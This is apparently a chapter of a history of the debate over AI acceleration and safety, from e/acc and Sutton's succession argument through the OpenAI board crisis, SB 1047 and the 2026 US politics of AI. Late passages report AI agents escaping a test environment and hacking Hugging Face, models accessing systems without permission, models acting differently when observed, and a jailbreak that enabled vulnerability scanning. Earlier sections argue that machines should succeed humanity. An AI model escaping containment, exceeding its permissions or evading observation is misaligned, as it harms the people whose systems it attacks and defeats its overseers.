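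Verdon still argues from physics. In 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for a documentary, and in the chapter list Hsu published in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, the "EAC Physics Framework" runs for nearly 23 minutes. Other chapters are called "Accelerate or Die" and "Doomers Power Centralization". The second-longest chapter, at almost 20 minutes, is "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". Hyperstition is a word from Land's old Warwick group for a fiction that makes itself true, and e/acc supporters use it to argue that people who keep predicting doom make it more likely, while optimists help to bring about something better.

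This defence of optimism is more interesting than the one from entropy, since founders and engineers do sometimes build what they have read about. But it is hard to reconcile with a thermodynamic tendency, because if stories about AI can change the outcome, physics hasn't already determined it. A warning can also prevent what it predicts just as easily as it can cause it.

### Machines as heirs

Beff's most contested view is about who should inherit the future. He writes that e/acc has no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he counts himself among its "post-humanists". Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and he thinks intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach it. He compares people who put humans at the centre of the future to those who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. He argues that humans would never have existed if each of our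 ancestral species had feared its own offshoots. But although that gives humans a reason to be pleased about the past, it would not have given *Homo erectus* a reason to welcome us.

A future of brilliant machines would be worth little if none of them could experience anything. Beff says there is no need to worry, because unconscious "zombies" would lose out to conscious minds. He offers no evidence for this, only the assumption that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. It may, but a machine could also plan and compete perfectly well without consciousness, and in that case competition would select for the zombies.

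A more careful case for succession comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist in Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for machines to take over the leading role and should not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that humanity has no single government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings tend to end up with the most resources and power.

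Most people in the safety camp would accept nearly all of that except the first step, because governments that disagree about most things have still agreed on treaties about particular weapons. The deeper disagreement is about how to feel about the machines. Sutton says people can choose to regard them as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified, and he prefers pride. He also sees the history of the universe as a grand sequence from dust to stars to life to things that living beings design, and thinks humanity should be glad to have brought about the latest stage.

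Sutton's argument doesn't rely on a theorem about entropy, so the objections to Beff's physics don't apply to it, but it has the same gap between "is" and "ought". Calling the machines offspring fills the gap only if they resemble children in the ways that matter, and parents usually hope to pass something on to their children and to still be alive when they have grown up. Sutton wants designers to give AI good values, much as parents try to do with their children, but the safety camp says nobody has solved the problem of how to do that.

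### What e/acc borrowed

Sutton quoted Moravec in his talk, so his idea of succession has a documented ancestor. Beff's debts vary a good deal more.

E/acc was plainly a reaction to effective altruism, which gave Beff a name to parody and an opponent. The *Notes* spell out the abbreviation in a footnote and contrast e/acc with the "anti-AGI factions of EA", a phrase that leaves room for other factions. The Moment of Zen podcast spent about 15 minutes on the differences between the two movements. Their ideas are also alike in one respect. Bostrom had treated the unused energy of stars as a loss of possible lives, and Beff wants civilisation to go out and collect that energy. But Beff doesn't cite Bostrom, and Bostrom concluded that safety mattered more than speed.

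The footnote on Land and capitalism is weak evidence of Land's influence, but the main text contains stronger evidence. Beff writes that the process is heading for what people often call the "technocapital singularity", an unusual phrase that appears in the opening of Land's "Meltdown" (1994). He may have picked it up from other people online, but he and Land are unlikely to have invented it separately. So e/acc descends from Land, at least in its vocabulary and its picture of capital.

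Effective accelerationism (e/acc) doesn't share Land's mood. *Effective Accelerationism* (Xenogothic, 2023), a blog post by one of the older accelerationists, disparagingly called the new movement a "centrist accelerationism". The investor Garry Tan objected to the older writer's description of e/acc, replying that "technological optimism" was at its core, that he was a moderate Democrat, and that its supporters wanted as much abundance for humans as possible. Land has also expressed support for e/acc, although he expected nothing human to survive. Tan and Beff don't obviously agree either, since abundance for humans is a strange goal for a movement with no allegiance to biology. Many people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles probably supported Tan's version.

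The Extropians' influence is the hardest to judge. Thirty years earlier, Max More's principles had already combined boundless growth, support for self-organising markets and optimism about overcoming limits. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, sounds like a tribute to them, but a physicist looking for the opposite of "entropic" could have arrived at it without reading More. The *Notes* don't mention the Extropians, and they reject transhumanism as too attached to the human form. More wanted to live for centuries himself, whereas Beff is prepared to let something else succeed humanity. On the Extropians' mailing list, the closest match for Beff's view was that of Yudkowsky in 1998, when he put the Singularity before humanity.

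## Manifestos and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023–2024

Before 2023, most people who argued about how fast to build AI had met each other or read the same blogs. ChatGPT gave them a much larger audience. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Nine days later, the institute published a list of answers explaining that other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

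More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Fortune (2023) named Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the first 1,100 signatories. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the month he signed. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio also signed. The letter gave several reasons to sign, including the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender and Gebru objected within days that talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from what companies were already doing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

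No laboratory paused. The letter called for a six-month pause and for systems that were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to meet that standard in six months, so a company that took it seriously had to expect a much longer pause.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, asked for much less. Its one-sentence statement of 30 May, reproduced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, though none of them had signed the March letter. The Center's LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, added that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, "but notably not Meta".

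The sentence did not mention a pause or any other policy, so people who wanted to stop AI could sign it alongside people who thought the best protection was to build AI first and carefully. In the spring of 2023, a person's view of the danger did not reliably predict whether they wanted to slow down.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen made his name with the Netscape web browser and now runs Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October 2023, is the best-known accelerationist text, though most of it is about economic growth in general.

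Marc Andreessen argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Like Hayek, he thinks markets will develop it better than planners would. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". The estimate is a good reason to want more innovation on average, but it is based on past inventions, so it cannot account for a disaster that has not happened yet. It also leaves out the harm a product does to people who do not buy it.

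Andreessen's argument about jobs is weaker. He says that comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why countries trade, guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". Ricardo showed that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, but not that the others will earn enough to live on. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for ten cents, and firms can buy as many machines as they like, employers may still hire the clerk, but not for more than ten cents an hour. People keep their wages only if machines stay scarce or people stay better at something, but Andreessen wants intelligence to become so abundant that it is "too cheap to meter".

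Andreessen goes further on AI than on any other subject, calling the deaths that follow from holding it back "a form of murder". Max More's proactionary principle was milder because it required weighing the harm of a restriction against the harm a technology might do, while Andreessen counts only the harm of restriction. By his reasoning, a company that rushed out a lethal system would also be guilty of murder, but he never considers that case.

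He seems to think he doesn't need to, because people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". He also believes that change "only happens on the margin", in small steps that people can test. Elsewhere he predicts an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights". It is hard to see how both can be true. Small steps are safe because people can undo them, and in a takeoff they might not have time to.

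Existential risk appears in the manifesto only as an enemy. Andreessen lists it with sustainability, "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle as names for a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". This puts Bostrom and Gebru on the same side, although neither would expect to be grouped with the other. He also says the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s, particularly rules on air pollution.

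The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". Beff Jezos and bayeslord, two of the founders of e/acc, come first only because the list is alphabetical and their Twitter names begin with a symbol. The list also includes Nick Land, Adam Smith, many free-market economists, the Futurist poet Filippo Marinetti and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Kurzweil is the only prominent transhumanist, and there are no Extropians.

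| Idea in the manifesto | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Trade leaves something for everybody to do | Ricardo, 1817 |
| Markets use knowledge that planners can't collect | Hayek, 1945 |
| More people means more ideas | The economist Julian Simon, 1981 |
| Technology speeds up its own progress | Kurzweil, around 2000 |
| Markets and technology form one "techno-capital machine" | Land, from the 1990s |
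| People should speed that machine up on purpose | e/acc, from 2022 |

Andreessen names Land and e/acc, so their influence is documented, but it is small. Nearly all the manifesto's arguments would remain without the last two rows of the table. He also reverses Land's view that the machine uses people until it can do without them, writing instead that it "works for us" and could help the world support 50 billion human beings. The manifesto omits e/acc's argument from entropy. It is mostly free-market economics from before e/acc, with a newer vocabulary and a much angrier tone. Andreessen calls it "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says he is no utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto is certainly political, since it names statism and socialism as enemies.

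### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied on 27 November with the essay "My techno-optimism". He called his position d/acc, where the "d" stood for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" matches the policy Bostrom proposed in 2002 of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who had taken part in the 1998 argument over Vinge, quotes much of the essay and argues with it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023).

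Buterin agreed with the accelerationists that technology has done far more good than harm, and that even a decade's delay is very damaging. He also shared their distrust of plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". But he agreed with the safety camp that AI is an exception, because it is "a new type of mind" that could overtake people and might wipe them out. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8% or 9%.

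He also sided with Yudkowsky against Hanson in doubting that competing AIs would keep each other in check, because one AI's lead could widen. Suppose one laboratory's AI is twice as capable as another's. If both double every year, that ratio stays the same. But if each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, then by the time the first has doubled, the second has grown by only a third, and the lead has become threefold. Beff's case for variety depends on leads not widening in this way.

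Buterin wanted people to build things that make attacks harder, such as air filters that stop the spread of disease and software that is difficult to hack. He thought societies that are hard to attack have less need for a strong central authority, and gave mountainous Switzerland as an example. He had no defensive technology for superintelligence, but hoped that people could connect their brains to computers to keep a real role in decisions.

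Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said Buterin's essay may be the only thing that both Andreessen and a popular account about extinction risk have ever shared approvingly. Buterin thought accelerationists listened because he took their greatest fear, a totalitarian world government, as seriously as extinction.

Nielsen admired the essay but thought it left out who would pay for defence. Defence mostly benefits people who haven't bought it, so markets supply too little. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines, for example, kept almost none of the value they created. He also doubted that anyone can sort technologies reliably into offensive and defensive ones. He worried most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and could destroy civilisation. If any exist, better defences may not be enough, and the only protection may be to keep people from learning how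 to make them.

Both camps could praise d/acc in 2023 partly because it required neither to give up much. Buterin later made more specific proposals, which very few accelerationists could accept. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled “d/acc”* (2025) reports that in January 2025 he proposed legal liability for AI developers and users, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%.

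### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, ten days before Buterin's essay appeared, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back.

Many people saw the dismissal as an attack by one camp on the other. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, quotes a young entrepreneur who within hours called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo", and Verdon, who predicted that nobody would trust doomers again. Journalists described a similar conflict in calmer terms. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) suggested the day after the dismissal that the conflict stemmed from how quickly Altman was turning AI into products. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a wider struggle between "doomers" and "boomers".

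There was some reason to think so. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, not investors. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. Employees who wanted Altman back alleged that the directors had said destroying the company could be "consistent with its mission".

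The board gave a different reason. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that Friday, it said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors could no longer do their job. The board gave no examples, and others supplied their own explanations.

The examples came out later, many of them in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her concerns began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with his own. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against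 each other. According to RTÉ, he had spent about a year collecting evidence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Altman put it down to misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board".

The law firm WilmerHale had already reached a similar conclusion about the cause after reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

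This review warrants some caution because a committee of the new board commissioned it, OpenAI published only a summary, and the company had an interest in hearing that safety was not the issue. But the former directors had the opposite incentive when they gave evidence in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Toner still talked mainly about honesty. Long before the trial, a person close to the board had also told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision.

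The vote count supports the same conclusion. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a majority against Altman required all four of the others. Toner and McCauley therefore needed the votes of Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither man came from effective altruism, and the most damaging evidence came from Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped to build OpenAI's products.

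Ideology still mattered in less direct ways. Open Philanthropy's grant had given Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and when he left in 2021, Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined. People who think a company might endanger everyone also have a stronger reason to insist that its chief executive tell them the truth. McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight was working just when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). One quarrel was explicitly about safety. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she told an interviewer in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed (Fortune (2024)).

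Ideology helps explain why OpenAI had a board able and willing to dismiss a successful chief executive. It explains much less about why the board lost confidence in Sam Altman, because a director with no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction could have voted the same way after reading Sutskever's memo.

The divide over AI safety explains Altman's return even less than it explains his firing. More than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, according to the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed their letter and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley left the board. During 2024 OpenAI broke up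 two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, and one of their leaders, Jan Leike, wrote as he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His dispute with OpenAI was about safety, but he resigned six months after the board crisis that the press had described in those terms.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that forced companies to take a position. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and protect employees who reported problems. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

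The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, as did Y Combinator, which Garry Tan now ran. So far this looked like the fight of the previous November. Other people did not take the sides that their earlier statements suggested:

| Who | In 2023 | On SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
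| Hassabis and Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Google opposed |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Musk and xAI | Musk signed the pause letter and started a rival laboratory | Musk supported |
| Meta | Absent from the extinction statement | Opposed |

OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that a state law would drive talent out of California. This position was consistent with believing in the danger, but it was also convenient because Congress was not close to passing a law. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI labs signed a letter supporting the bill, several of them against their own employer's position.

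The alliances were just as mixed outside the industry. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had no connection with effective altruism, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it despite having no connection with e/acc. Many academics who wanted to keep publishing models for anyone to use feared that developers would become liable for how others used them. Yann LeCun opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, supported it.

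Commercial interest doesn't fully explain which side each firm took either. The Economist had expected the leading firms, with their closed models, to favour caution, and the smaller firms that were catching up to oppose it. But OpenAI and Google, which were ahead and kept their best models closed, opposed the bill alongside Meta and the startups. Anthropic and xAI were willing to see it passed although they would have had to obey it too, but Musk may have welcomed the inconvenience to OpenAI.

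The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model used for something dangerous could do just as much harm.

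## The divide in American politics, 2025–2026

The safety camp gained influence in the federal government first. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and the following month his administration set up an AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Open Philanthropy helped pay for fellows who advised members of Congress on AI.

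Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had backed Trump partly because he promised to do this. In a July 2024 podcast quoted by Techdirt, a technology blog, they described discussing AI with him over a three-hour dinner. Horowitz recalled Trump saying that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because the world would be very bad if China won.

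Several of Trump's officials came from Thiel's circle. David Sacks, whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had been a senior executive at PayPal under Thiel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been Thiel's chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel spent about $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. Vance had also cited Curtis Yarvin approvingly, but on dismissing civil servants rather than on AI. These personal and financial ties came mostly through PayPal and venture capital, and e/acc's argument from physics played no visible part in the administration's policy.

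Vance set out that policy at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that governments should consider whether safety rules requested by a large, established company would help the public or the company. Andreessen had made the same argument in 2023. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

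The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, listed more than 90 measures to remove regulations, build data centres and sell American AI to allies. Its title began with "Winning the Race", and its aim was for the US government to make the country dominant. Beff and Andreessen had different reasons for wanting speed, and Beff distrusts central authority. The plan also included measures that safety researchers wanted, such as research into how models work internally and tests of whether they could help someone build a weapon. In June, the administration had removed the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name but kept the institute open.

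Congress was less willing to help. Sacks supported a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. In August the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former congressmen, one from each party, started a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted regulation. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

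### Thiel's lectures and the October 2025 statement

Thiel had once been one of Yudkowsky's most important donors. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. According to The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

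Thiel's reasoning is less strange than the example. He argues that frightened people will accept a lot of control in return for safety, and that stopping a technology everywhere requires a power nobody can escape. He therefore thinks that whoever talks most about the end of the world could come to rule it. Buterin feared the same kind of government, and Bostrom's original list of existential risks included a permanent global tyranny. This is a reason to fear one remedy, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and a treaty between a few governments need not turn into a world state.

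Thiel also expects less from AI than either camp does. In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. He was already complaining about technological stagnation when he was funding the Singularity Institute, so he may have changed his mind about AI safety less than his language suggests. Someone who thinks progress is too slow and doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept controls on research.

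On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in its 2023 letter, publishing a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as they had signed earlier warnings. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

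Bannon's and Beck's views did not come from effective altruism, and Bannon had spent years attacking the power of technology companies. People could therefore support the safety camp's most drastic demand without sharing its intellectual origins or most of its other views. The statement was short enough that its signatories did not have to agree on why superintelligence was dangerous.

### What the administration did to AI companies in 2026

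By the middle of 2026, the US government, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, was telling some of them what they could release. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Siddiqui, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, 2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. ABC News reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

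The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that let users scan software for weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. The order came only three days after the launch, and Anthropic called it disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The ban turned out to be temporary.

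| When | Company | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic | Barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone |
| Late June | OpenAI | Got it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
| June | Meta | Pressed it to let officials examine models before release, which Meta had so far refused |
| Early August | All developers of advanced models | Set up a voluntary security review before release |

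These measures addressed security, mainly hacking. None of them limited the capabilities of the models companies could train, so they were much narrower than the pause the safety camp had asked for in 2023. But a government that can withdraw a product three days after launch has more power over AI companies than SB 1047 would have given California before any harm had occurred.

Techdirt's Mike Masnick wrote on 29 June that he had heard only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz, who might have been expected to be furious. He concluded that they had never cared about the policy and wanted access to the president. A kinder explanation is that their silence was consistent with Horowitz's 2024 statement that the government should regulate when something happens that needs it, since officials could claim that a working jailbreak was such a thing. They may also have thought it unwise to criticise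 Trump in public, but their silence is weak evidence for any of these motives.

### Coxon's resignation and the call for a slower pace

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic announced that its own models had reached real computer systems without permission, and the two announcements came about a week apart. Also in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, signed a petition asking the government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

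Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, brought the argument to a much larger audience when he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

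Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon thought it fell short because researchers who could see the danger kept working, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

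He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. It is therefore hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He also hadn't been there long enough to see much. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he warned about what competition would make it do later. He had noticed what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

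Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to work at MIRI, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is one person's judgement, but his statement about the lack of a plan is harder to dismiss because he was describing the state of his own work.

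On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that companies should leave more time between big advances to test each model properly. He was most worried by how OpenAI's agents had behaved at Hugging Face, where they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He promised to give outside evaluators about the same access to Anthropic as employees have, and he wanted companies to agree on safety standards with some help from government.

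Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours. Altman agreed too, and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In a later post, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

It is hard to know what that commits anyone to, because a company can always say it would otherwise have gone faster, and nobody outside can check. Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, thought pacing would not be enough. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes his warning that models increasingly recognise when they are being watched, so researchers are losing the ability to find out how they behave unobserved. If he is right, extra time for testing will be less useful than Amodei hopes.

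### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump answered on Monday 14 September, posting that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

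ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that in the same posts Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. That claim is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, as is his remark to Horowitz two years earlier that AI was very scary. He may have meant that ordinary misuse is a real danger and a machine takeover is not, a reasonable distinction that he did not make in the posts.

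That week an official Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to present effective altruists as the enemy. Trump then rejected "globalist" control of AI on 22 September (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

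Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the same accusation in February, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He said the company was using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Those two limits have little to do with machines taking over the world, and many people who have never heard of effective altruism would support them.

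David Sacks, by then a former official but still advising Trump, gave a more developed version, describing organisations with links to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushed for regulation and would handicap the United States. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, confirms that money and people connect effective altruism to OpenAI and Anthropic.

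Sacks is right about much of the safety camp's origins, but those origins don't make its warnings false or explain who was giving them in September. Altman had opposed SB 1047, and Musk had spent years fighting OpenAI over other things. Effective altruism's demographics also made it an easy target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, three-quarters were white, and the average age was about 32. A politician who wants voters to distrust an argument can point out that young, highly educated left-wingers are making it.

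Trump and Sacks also gave conflicting explanations of the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks suspected that the companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. A law could bankrupt a company or protect it from competitors, depending on the law's provisions, but it could not do both.

Sacks's direct reply to Amodei and Altman was much better than his talk of a complex. He wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, he would support a decision to slow down, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Vance likewise said that people building Frankenstein should stop before asking the government for regulation.

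This is a fair challenge to any company that is well ahead, since it could use up some of its lead and still be in front, but it is less fair to companies that are almost level. If Anthropic stopped for six months and OpenAI did not, the frontier would move nearly as fast as before and Anthropic would have less influence over it. The companies could avoid this by stopping together, but competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law unless the government approves. Altman also said he needed the government's help with other countries, which no American company can bind. A company can still take smaller steps alone, such as admitting evaluators, and Sacks was right to ask for them.

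### Who pays for the argument

Tyler Johnston, who leads a group that monitors AI companies, gave the most detailed answer to the charge that safety advocates were running a paid campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". The use of all nine rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other political groups with industry ties.

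Johnston concluded that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He conceded that safety groups are well funded too. He also found critics with no known connection to the industry, and a few on the left who think warnings about extinction are the companies' own hype.

He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he can show who was prominent among them, but not what share of all criticism came from the industry. Many people reacting independently to a post with over 100 million views could also have caused the sudden rise in criticism. He does establish that people with a financial interest in fast AI development were repeating the attacks, and that the White House was sharing them.

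Election money is easier to count. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, roughly six times what Anthropic gave to Public First. Effective altruist donors have spent far more than Anthropic's gift on AI safety, but most of that paid for research and training. A fair comparison depends on whether a university grant counts as political spending. Sacks would say it does, because researchers' findings become arguments for regulation, but that standard would also count Nvidia's research budget as spending on the accelerationist side.

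### What voters thought

The campaign did not obviously persuade the public. In a Politico poll from the same week, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump's voters called it almost certain, the same share as among Kamala Harris's. Hashim and colleagues cite other surveys in which 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, and 60% wanted to slow down to make sure AI was safe even if China got ahead. (Their newsletter, Transformer, belongs to a journalism centre that AI safety donors help to fund, but they did not conduct the polls.)

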